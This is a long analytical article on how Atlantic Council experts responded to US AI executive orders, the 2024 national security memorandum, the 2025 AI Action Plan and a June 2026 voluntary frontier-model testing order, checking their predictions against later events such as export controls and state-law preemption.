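# Atlantic Council expert reactions to US AI executive orders and the 2025 AI Action Plan

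## The four policy documents and how the Atlantic Council's experts responded

The Atlantic Council is a Washington think tank that works on foreign policy and security. When a government makes a large announcement, its editors often gather a few paragraphs each from staff and fellows and post them together under the label "Experts react", usually within a day or so. They did this, or something close to it, for most of the big US decisions on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2023 to 2026.

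Four of those decisions, all within 21 months, took US policy from President Joe Biden's approach to President Donald Trump's. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 and a national security memorandum on AI (the NSM) a year later. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and his administration released America's AI Action Plan that July. In June 2026 Trump signed another executive order, which moved partway back towards government testing of AI models and is therefore a useful check on what the experts had said about the earlier four decisions.

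### The Council and its formats

The Atlantic Council dates its founding to 1961 and gives its mission as "renewing the Atlantic community", which it pursues through close ties with governments, companies and civil society groups. Most of its writing on AI comes from the five teams in its Technology Programs: the GeoTech Center, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), and the Democracy + Tech, Cyber Statecraft and Capacity Building initiatives. Fellows from the Council's economics, Europe and energy centres contribute when a policy touches their field. In November 2025 the Atlantic Council (2025) launched a GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members include legislators from both parties and industry executives. The commission published its main report on 1 June 2026, one day before Trump signed his new order, but the report is a long policy roadmap, separate from the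 experts' quick reactions.

The Atlantic Council takes no formal position on the four policy documents. Its *Intellectual Independence Policy* states that the organisation "does not adopt or advocate positions on particular matters" and that publications carry the views of their authors. It would therefore be wrong to write that "the Atlantic Council criticised the plan", even if every contributor had done so. A column by the Council's president also carries only the president's views. The policy guards against pressure from funders by requiring donors to leave the Council in control of what it publishes, but it does not cover contributors' other jobs.

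The first collection, the Atlantic Council's *What does Biden’s new executive order mean for the future of AI?*, is typical of the format. It opens with a short introduction by the editors and a list of names, each with a headline. The comments follow, each one to five paragraphs long and signed with the author's name and post. Some authors are staff, and others are nonresident fellows, who hold a title at the Council but usually work elsewhere. Rachel Gillum, for instance, signed as a nonresident fellow at the DFRLab and as a vice president at Salesforce, a software company with a stake in AI rules. She wrote that the order's impact would depend largely on how the private sector reacted to it, which may well be right, but readers should know that she works in that sector.

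Other Washington think tanks use much the same methods. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) also uses the "Experts React" label, for *Unpacking the Trump Administration's Plan to Win the AI Race*. In *Noteworthy* (2025), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) annotated the text of the AI Action Plan passage by passage.

### The documents

An executive order is a president's written instruction to executive branch agencies. It can draw on powers that Congress has already granted, but it cannot create new law. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for red-teaming, or testing a model by trying to make it fail or do harm. It also invoked the Defense Production Act to make developers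 of the most capable models report their own test results to the government. Other provisions covered the labelling of AI-generated content, visas for skilled workers, a pilot scheme to give researchers computing power, and the government's own use of AI. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* also lists studies of AI risk and protections for workers and consumers. Trump later rescinded the order, but agencies had already finished much of the work, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*.

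Executive Order 14110 also called for a separate memorandum on national security, which Biden issued as NSM-25 on 24 October 2024. It gives instructions to the heads of the defence, intelligence and other departments with a security role. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and to build an international framework for governing AI. It made NIST's AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for developers willing to have their models tested before and after release. The Department of Energy remained responsible for assessing nuclear risks. Intelligence agencies had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt them. A classified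 annex covered adversaries' use of AI, among other topics.

The NSM remained in force for more than sixteen months after the order that had called for it was revoked. Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 along with its associated guidance. This left a gap, at least on paper, because the old guidance ended immediately while officials had 90 days, until early September, to issue a new policy on how national security agencies govern their AI. Commentators disagree about the direction of the change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) presents it as a shift from putting governance first to putting fast adoption first, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, takes the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs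 of a more careful administration. Both readings have some support, since Trump blamed his predecessors for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to bring in the most advanced models without delay, but also required testing and verification of the systems they adopt.

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 by signing Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders. Executive Order 14110 is item (ggg) of section 2, according to the notes to the US Code that CustomsMobile reproduces. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled order, and directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use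 and buy AI, and the President's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Trump has not restored Biden's order since, and neither of his two AI directives of June 2026 revives its reporting duty.

The AI Action Plan appeared on 23 July 2025, 181 days after Trump had asked for it. The law firm Skadden's briefing *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes it as a policy blueprint, and it has no legal force of its own. It lists goals, each followed by "recommended policy actions" for particular agencies, under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. For example, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk, and the budget office was to find regulations that hinder AI and have them changed. The plan also provided for selling American chips, models and applications abroad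 as a package. The administration used executive orders for binding instructions, and Trump signed some the day the plan appeared, including one to speed up permits for data centres. The plan can lapse without formal repeal, and its standing in late 2026 depends on how far agencies have carried out its recommendations.

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 under which companies may voluntarily give the government access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for thirty days before public release. Officials can use this time to look for cybersecurity threats. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

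### Who responded, and to what

Eleven people commented on Executive Order 14110 on the day it was issued. One refers to "today's" order, and another to an international code of conduct released "just this morning". Five were Council staff and six were fellows or affiliates. Four of the six gave an outside employer: Gillum; Newton Campbell, who ran space programmes at an Australian research consortium; Frances Burwell of the consultancy McLarty Associates; and Ramayya Krishnan, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

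The experts responded to the NSM more slowly and read it more closely. The Democracy + Tech Initiative asked ten people to annotate the text and published what it called a "markup" in January 2025, as DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*. The ten were Council staff and fellows and outside "industry experts", but the introduction lists their names without their affiliations. It also misdates Executive Order 14110 to April 2024. Biden had only weeks or days left in office when the markup was published, and the organisers explained that the experts had commented on principles worth carrying forward, not on the memorandum as a policy instrument. The markup therefore contains little on whether a memorandum was the right tool, and its main findings concern safeguards and vague definitions.

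For the revocation there is no such collection. The Council appears never to have published one. Its quick reaction to the inauguration, the Atlantic Council's *What Trump’s inaugural address means for the world*, has five experts on the border, the Panama Canal, tariffs and Ukraine, and nothing on AI. The nearest thing to a response is a post of 23 January 2025 by Will LaRivee, a GeoTech Center fellow, on the Atlantic Council's blog New Atlanticist. LaRivee gave the repeal one sentence and went on to defend a different Biden order, which offered federal land for AI data centres. (Trump revoked that one too, on the day of the Action Plan.)

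Within a week, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that matched a leading American one on several tasks, and attention turned to that. Frederick Kempe, the Council's president, wrote a column about the AI race with China and did not mention the revocation. Kenton Thibaut's *What DeepSeek's breakthrough says (and doesn't say) about the 'AI race'* (2025) did not mention it either. The post argues that Washington needed a clearer idea of what good AI governance looks like, and the review of Biden's policies that Trump had ordered five days earlier would have been the obvious example. Perhaps the revocation did not seem important because it was one line in a list of nearly eighty cancelled orders. Evidence of what these experts thought of it has to come from what they wrote before and after it.

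The Atlantic Council returned to its usual format for the AI Action Plan, posting nine comments by nine authors on the day of the plan's release. Nitansha Bansal of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative wrote one comment alone and another with Ananya Kumar of the GeoEconomics Center. China published its own plan for global AI governance three days later, and six Council experts compared the two plans in *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) covers the June 2026 order and has ten contributors, all from the Technology Programs and three of them nonresident.

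### How far the record can be trusted

The experts' predictions are worth checking against events because they were attributed and dated before anyone could know how the policies would turn out, and because several of the experts had worked on technology policy inside the government. Lloyd Whitman, then head of the GeoTech Center, had served in the White House science office under both Barack Obama and Trump.

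A tally of the comments, such as six critics out of nine, would reflect the editors' choice of contributors as much as expert opinion. The contributors also mostly answered different questions. Joseph Webster, an energy specialist, wrote about power lines and batteries in the Action Plan and did not discuss its treatment of AI safety, but his silence is not evidence that he approved of it. For the comparison of the US and Chinese plans, the editors gave each of the six authors a separate question, which left them almost no occasion to disagree with one another.

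Speed also has a drawback. Steven Tiell, a nonresident fellow, wrote that Executive Order 14110 did not mention transparency or explainability, among other things. Later in the same piece, Carole House, another nonresident fellow, praised the order for prioritizing transparency, and Burwell listed transparency for consumers among its aims. They disagreed about what the text contains, and a slower process would probably have caught this.

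Comparisons over time are the hardest to make because the contributors kept changing. The five collections have 46 contributor slots, filled by 34 people, and nobody appears in all five. Trisha Ray of the GeoTech Center appears in four, the most of anyone. Only Ray and Graham Brookie, who heads the Council's technology work, commented on both Biden's executive order and Trump's Action Plan, and only Tiell commented on both Biden's order and the June 2026 order. In October 2023, more than half the contributors were fellows or affiliates. In July 2025, all nine were listed with Council posts, none of them as a nonresident, and the only outside job listed was a professorship. Any difference in tone between the 2023 and 2025 responses may be partly because most of the experts were different people.

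## Whether an executive order can bind AI companies and outlast a president

The eleven people who commented on Executive Order 14110 disagreed about how strong it was, partly because they meant different things by strength. An order has legal force over a company if ignoring it would break the law. An order without legal force can still influence companies, because the federal government buys a lot of software and industry often follows federal agencies' standards. Whether or not an order has legal force, a later president can cancel it with a signature. Biden's order had a little legal force and more influence, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

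### The reporting duty

Biden's order drew its legal force from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for the national defence and demand information from it. Section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model capable enough to pose a serious security risk. Each company had to report its training plans, its defences against intruders, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, the company had to report what it had already found about certain dangers, such as help with making biological weapons or exploiting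 software flaws.

Because that definition was vague, the order provisionally applied the reporting duty to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10^26 threshold. No publicly known model had reached that threshold in October 2023, so at first the duty applied to the few companies planning larger models.

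The order only required companies to report. A company whose tests gave alarming results could still release its model, because the order gave no official the power to stop it. The Act set the maximum penalty for wilfully withholding a report at a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

### The dispute of October 2023

Maia Hamin of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative saw the most potential in this duty. In the Atlantic Council collection, she called the NIST standards and the compulsory disclosure a "one-two punch" that might produce something like pre-release testing without waiting for Congress. The order did connect the two, since companies were to report results based on NIST's guidance once it existed. But it did not require companies to run the tests, and neither the guidance nor the reporting system was complete by January 2025. The Biden White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce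 Department had used the Act to obtain reports from leading developers. That September, the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. NIST's guidance on the misuse of such models had reached only a second draft.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with NIST's AI Safety Institute, which then tested models from both companies before release. Hamin was therefore right that pre-release testing could start without Congress, although it started through these agreements rather than the Defense Production Act.

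Ramayya Krishnan valued the order because it went beyond companies' existing voluntary promises, and called its commitments on safety, security and reliability the strongest he had seen anywhere. This was a fair judgement about reporting on frontier models in October 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. It is harder to defend for regulation in general, because China's rules on generative AI, in force since that August, already required security assessments of many services offered to the public.

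Frances Burwell wrote that the EU's AI Act would be legislation "with enforcement, including significant fines", while the order depended on the government's influence in the market. She did not mention the Defense Production Act, which imposed a real legal duty, but the size of the EU's penalties supports her comparison. The Act, adopted in 2024, sets fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for banned uses of AI, and up to 3 percent for developers of general-purpose models who break their obligations. Burwell still thought that spreading good practice through federal purchasing was "a worthwhile experiment" whose results would take some time to appear. The budget office issued its guidance on buying AI in the autumn of 2024, and Trump ordered a revision in January 2025.

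Steven Tiell called Biden's order "vaporware", meaning software that a company announces and never delivers. He conceded that it would get agencies talking and investigating, but he expected actual regulation to be several years away. The label was wrong for the order as a whole, because agencies completed much of what it asked of them. It was accurate for the part that mattered most to developers, the permanent reporting rule, which never took effect.

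Newton Campbell called the order "quite aggressive" but necessary, and expected court challenges and regulatory burdens that might slow AI development. No court ruled on the reporting requirement. Companies had little to challenge while the permanent rule was only a proposal, and the occasional reports required of a handful of developers were a light burden. Campbell may have been reacting more to the length of the order, which set tasks for dozens of agencies, than to its demands on companies.

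### What the revocation ended

Lloyd Whitman made the most accurate forecast in the Atlantic Council collection, warning that much of the order's "teeth" would require rule-making that takes time, that courts can review and that a future administration can revoke. If the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule, the new administration would normally have needed a formal procedure with public notice and comment to repeal it. Because the rule was still a proposal, Trump could end it with only his signature.

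The revocation ended Biden's instruction to collect reports and any tasks that agencies had not completed. It did not change the Defense Production Act, so another president could impose the reporting duty again. Published reports and guidance remained, as did the national security memorandum and the companies' voluntary agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Trump's review then covered most of the finished work, and agencies could keep any policy the reviewers did not see as an obstacle.

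The AI Safety Institute survived in altered form. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it kept testing models. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Whitman's warning was about legal instruments, which are easier to cancel than an institution, but a president can still change whom an institution reports to.

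### Federal money and state AI laws

After the duty Biden had placed on AI companies ended and no federal law replaced it, states became the main source of binding AI rules in the United States. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds. In the Atlantic Council collection on the plan, Graham Brookie asked how the administration would use this power to reward states it saw as aligned and cut funding for others.

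Trump issued a new executive order on 11 December 2025. Simon, Levi and colleagues (2025) explain in *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* that it made a "minimally burdensome" national standard the policy of the United States and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with it. A litigation task force was to argue, among other things, that such laws unconstitutionally regulate trade between states. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces that argument to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but is more troubled by the order's funding provision, which covers the discretionary grants of every federal department, potentially billions of dollars. The provision's wording is somewhat softer than the think tank's account suggests, because it tells agencies to determine whether they may attach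 conditions to the grants. A state with a conflicting law might then have to promise not to enforce it while receiving the money.

The order could not cancel any state law by itself. Mondaq's *The Federal AI Preemption Push* lists three ways state rules could be overridden: a successful lawsuit, a regulation within an agency's existing powers, or an act of Congress. It also reports doubts among legal experts about whether the administration can make grants depend on a state's policy choices. Bateman, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws*, concluded that the order drew even more attention to Congress.

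By June 2026 the most visible result was a court case. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the Justice Department had joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. States were still passing laws, including New York and California, which had passed laws on frontier models. Members of Congress were circulating a bipartisan draft that would temporarily suspend certain state laws. So Brookie had identified a real source of pressure, but the threat to funding had not stopped the states from legislating.

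### Voluntary testing under the June 2026 order

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relied on AI companies' consent. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a framework for voluntary access lasting up to 30 days.

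The Atlantic Council's editors described this period as thirty days before public release. The order's text places it before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", which get the model ahead of the public, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reads it the same way. Raul Brens, the director of the GeoTech Center, doubted that thirty days would give slower institutions enough time. He noted that Washington had needed about two months to coordinate a response to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities that Anthropic had announced in April. Thirty days is also a maximum, since the order says "up to", and an earlier version allowed ninety, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Hospitals and utilities that qualify as trusted partners would have some additional time before the public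 release, but the order leaves the length of that stage to the developer.

The other contributors to the Atlantic Council collection were divided over whether voluntary participation was enough. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the Council's Technology Programs, found the order promising but could easily imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting for officials. She added that companies could hardly share an understanding of classified criteria, and that the NSA's new role overlapped with CAISI's. Tiell wrote that voluntary frameworks "consistently fail" to settle liability, incident reporting or purchasing standards. He also objected that hospitals, utilities and state governments would have to act on assessments they could not check. Kit Conklin, a nonresident fellow at the GeoTech Center, thought a voluntary process with strong confidentiality was much better than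 licensing, which he thought would risk giving up the lead to China. Nitansha Bansal saw a possible shift from innovation at all costs to "innovation with caution" and asked whether voluntary tests would grow into regulation.

Matt Petit, another nonresident fellow, read section 3(c) as a ban on mandatory licensing and quoted a phrase that does not appear in the published order. The clause provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement, so it does not affect any power officials have under other laws.

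They used such a power ten days later. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented for AI models. The letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, including access by any foreign person, even the company's own foreign employees. Reuters (2026), citing a copy of the letter, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Rasser (2026), who in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and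 Shutting AI Down* blames the lack of any standard evaluation process or proportionate remedy. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the government has controlled exports of encryption software for decades, but that its use of export controls here went against the approach Trump had just announced.

The government put gentler pressure on OpenAI over its next model. At the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, and twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, since no developer could see what had happened to Anthropic and still regard a request as optional. His inference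 from the timing is reasonable, although the OpenAI statement he quotes mentions a request and no threat. Some companies still took their time. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that the White House was still urging Meta to sign a testing agreement in late June.

These events don't fit either side of the experts' argument very well. DeBlanc-Knowles had worried that developers would ignore a voluntary process, but the two that released the most advanced models that month did what officials wanted. Conklin had preferred the voluntary process because it was not licensing, but within weeks officials were deciding who could use particular models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Under a published licensing law, companies would at least have known what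 the conditions were.

The framework is hard to judge because the administration has kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The order made the tests classified but did not require the framework to be secret. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. He had not done so by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Tiell's objection about transparency has therefore held up better than any other prediction about this order. Brens's question remains open because the Anthropic and OpenAI episodes came before the framework existed, and no public record shows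 how long officials have spent on a model since.

Trump added another voluntary measure on 29 September, an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It covers more than the June order, which dealt only with cyber abilities, and it partly answers Bansal, because the signatories accept that it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Anthropic's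 chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said after the meeting that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

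## How the government should use AI, and whether agencies can carry out the orders

In the Atlantic Council's October 2023 collection, Graham Brookie considered the rules for the government's own use of AI more notable than the rules for companies in Executive Order 14110, and added that government bodies would have to "walk the walk". There is a good case for his emphasis, because federal agencies decide who gets benefits, visas and security clearances, and people cannot take their business elsewhere when an agency's software makes a mistake.

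### Rights and transparency in Executive Order 14110

Steven Tiell's disagreement with Carole House over transparency was part of his broader criticism of the order. He compared the order with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that the White House science office had published a year earlier. One of the Blueprint's five principles covers notice and explanation, and another covers access to a human alternative. Tiell wrote that the order contained "no mention" of eight related ideas and had moved from a rights-based approach to a risk-based one.

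The text in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) settles most of the dispute.

| What Tiell found missing | What the order contains |
|---|---|
| Notice | Notice of the government's use of AI (section 10.1) and notice to recipients of public benefits (7.2) |
| Recourse and redress | Neither word, but "human consideration and remedies" for adverse decisions (10.1) and appeals to human reviewers (7.2) |
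| Transparency | Yearly instructions for publishing agencies' uses of AI (10.1); encouragement to regulators to clarify what they expect of companies (8) |
| Explainability | Not the word, but the same encouragement covers companies' ability to explain their use of AI (8) |
| Consent | Only in a reference to "non-consensual" intimate images |
| Opt-in and opt-out | Nothing |

Tiell was wrong about notice and transparency, and in substance about recourse and redress. He was right about consent and opting in and out, and nearly right about explainability. House was right that the order dealt with transparency, but calling it a priority was generous, because it is not one of the order's eight guiding principles.

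The strongest of these provisions are in section 10.1, which applies only to federal agencies. It required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, these were to include checking data quality, looking for discrimination and offering human review. According to the order, the practices were derived partly from the Blueprint, which Tiell thought the order had left behind. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, likewise find that OMB's guidance drew directly on the Blueprint. People refused a federal benefit therefore stood to gain much of what Tiell wanted. His criticism does fairly describe the order's effect on companies, since people turned down by a private company's software gained no new right to notice or appeal.

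OMB issued the guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2024. Each agency had 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer. The guidance also went further than the order on one of Tiell's points by requiring agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of some AI-enabled decisions in favour of a human.

### The national security memorandum

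The March 2024 guidance did not cover "national security systems", a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified work. When some members of the public objected, OMB (2024) replied that agencies needed to manage the risks in those systems, but that the guidance was the wrong place for such rules because of the laws behind it. Executive Order 14110 had left those systems to the promised national security memorandum.

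Trisha Ray had noted the importance of that memorandum in October 2023. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, updated in January 2023, left what she called a void around law enforcement, border control and other uses of AI outside war. She expected the memorandum to fill it "only partially", and she was right. The NSM and its framework applied to AI used in policing or border control only if the AI was part of a national security system. OMB's guidance covered other federal systems. Neither the NSM nor the OMB guidance governed state and local police, who do most of the policing in the United States.

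Biden's memorandum required each covered agency to have a Chief AI Officer, a governance board and a yearly inventory of its riskier uses of AI. The detailed rules are in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the White House used two documents partly because officials could amend the framework more easily than the memorandum.

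The framework prohibited nine kinds of use. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not remove the human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some prohibitions were conditional. For example, agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only after rigorous testing and under the oversight of trained staff. The Pentagon's policy continued to govern autonomous weapons.

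A second category, "high-impact" uses, included using biometrics to track people in real time and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before using AI for these purposes, an agency had to assess the risks and benefits, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start following these practices, and Trump was president by then. A Chief AI Officer could waive a practice for up to a year at a time, for example if following it would unacceptably impede critical operations.

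CSIS argues that these rules could speed up adoption rather than slow it. Officials tend to avoid new tools when they fear breaking a rule they have never heard of. With a clear list of prohibitions, they know what they may do.

### What the markup found

The DFRLab markup of January 2025 praised the NSM's commitment to responsible use, its risk management and its requirement for unclassified reports. Privacy and civil liberties officials did have to report at least once a year, publicly as far as secrecy allowed, and departments had to publish the number of waivers. But the inventory of high-impact uses went to the president's national security adviser, with no requirement to publish it. The markup's published summary does not attribute any of the comments to a particular contributor.

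The contributors also criticised broad definitions, such as that of "national security systems". The drafters of the NSM inherited that definition from a federal statute, but it still matters because it determines how much the public learns. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to list their uses of AI but exempts national security systems and the intelligence agencies.

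The criticism of training and accountability is weaker, at least as the summary puts it. The experts worried about inadequate training, deliberate misuse and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily). The NSM already lists all of these risks in very similar words and directs agency heads to manage them. The summary's warning about overreliance on AI is similarly weak because the framework required agencies to guard against it. A stronger objection would have been that agencies largely policed themselves, since each wrote its own training and its own Chief AI Officer granted the waivers.

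The contributors had a stronger case when they called some of the prohibitions narrow. For example, the framework barred agencies from using AI to "adjudicate or otherwise render a final determination" of a person's immigration classification, including in asylum cases. But a program in a national security system could still read an asylum seeker's file, rate the claim as weak and recommend refusal, and a busy officer could sign off on the recommendation. Because the officer would have made the final determination, the prohibition would not apply, even if the officer accepted every recommendation the program made.

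The program would still count as high-impact, because it significantly influences the outcome. The agency would have to test it, train the officer and provide human oversight, unless the Chief AI Officer waived one of those practices. But the minimum practices did not require the agency to tell the asylum seeker about the program or let them appeal its use. The framework reserved those safeguards for federal personnel, such as an employee fired partly because of an AI system's output. Asylum seekers could at most use whatever complaints procedure the agency had.

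A wider ban on any AI influence over asylum decisions might have ruled out software that translates documents or finds missing pages. The drafters could have avoided this by banning recommendations on the outcome while allowing clerical help. The word "solely" leaves a similar loophole in the rule against tracking people for exercising their rights, because the rule would not cover an agency that had any second reason for tracking a protester.

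The framework presumably lapsed along with the NSM when Trump issued NSPM-11 in June 2026. The White House text has no comparable list of prohibited uses. It bars national security agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

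That may be too harsh on some points. NSPM-11 orders a training curriculum that covers the limitations of AI, which was one of the markup's concerns. It also calls for a new governance policy that is as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules include remedies for people affected by AI, so the new policy could in principle give an asylum seeker more recourse than Biden's framework did.

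### Staff, money and overlapping duties

The experts agreed more consistently that agencies lacked capacity than they did about any of these rules. In 2023 Newton Campbell warned that the government's skills gap was growing and that funding might not match the new programmes. House said the order gave agencies many tasks, possibly without the money to do them, and that they were still behind on privacy goals set under Obama. Rachel Gillum welcomed the order's attempt to recruit "desperately needed" AI specialists, but thought agencies needed the means to enforce anti-discrimination law and needed to coordinate better.

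Brookie raised the same problem in the Atlantic Council's July 2025 collection on the AI Action Plan, asking whether the government would have enough expertise and funding after cuts to budgets and staff. He mentioned cuts at the State Department and the National Science Foundation. The cuts at the foundation could affect AI research and the training of new specialists.

Biden and Trump both acknowledged the shortage of staff. Executive Order 14110 planned a "national surge" in hiring, with faster procedures and special pay. The NSM referred to a "shortfall" of AI talent within government. NSPM-11 orders agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and to set up a reserve of outside experts. None of these directives could supply the money, and each has a clause making its execution subject to funding from Congress. CSIS noted in its account of the NSM that agencies had long struggled to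 reform how they hire staff and buy technology.

Hiring picked up at first, and by October 2024 the Biden White House counted more than 250 AI specialists recruited through the surge. The surge relied partly on the US Digital Service, a team that brought technologists into government. Trump turned that team into the Department of Government Efficiency on his first day in office, and 21 of its staff resigned together the following month. In March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, another in-house technology team. That August, the government's personnel director said he expected about 300,000 fewer federal employees by the end of the year. That total does not show how many AI specialists left, but the loss of the two teams removed people whose job was to help other agencies with technology.

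The administration then began recruiting again, launching the US Tech Force in December 2025 with a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that only 10 had started work by early June. That figure covers only one programme's first six months, and agencies may have hired specialists in other ways. But Trump's June 2026 order relied on the Tech Force to increase cybersecurity hiring within 60 days, so the slow start gives some support to Brookie's doubt.

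In the Atlantic Council collection on that order, Sara Ann Brackett gave the most concrete example of overlapping duties. The order required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found with AI. NIST already runs the National Vulnerability Database, which had a historically large backlog, and NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were duplicating each other's work on it. An inspector general had criticised this duplication and the lack of funding only a week earlier. Brackett objected that the order brought in a third agency without resolving either problem.

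The order offered AI tools to state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators, many of which are short of money and staff. Safa Shahwan Edwards saw no matching investment in training, and warned that access to the tools would not guarantee that these organisations could use them well.

### Everyday government use

In the same collection, Tiell described the June 2026 order as almost entirely about security and asked how agencies should use AI responsibly once they had it. He said, for example, that the Department of Health and Human Services and its Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services were already using AI in clinical settings and in decisions about benefits. He wanted clear accountability for when things go wrong, and called enforceable rules for the public sector "largely unaddressed".

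That was a fair criticism of the order, but OMB had already addressed a large part of the problem. On 3 April 2025 it replaced the Biden guidance with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which kept the idea of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must monitor these systems, provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals to people affected, and stop using any system that does not comply. They must also publish their waivers, with reasons. The rules are meant for cases such as an AI system that helps decide who receives a federal health benefit.

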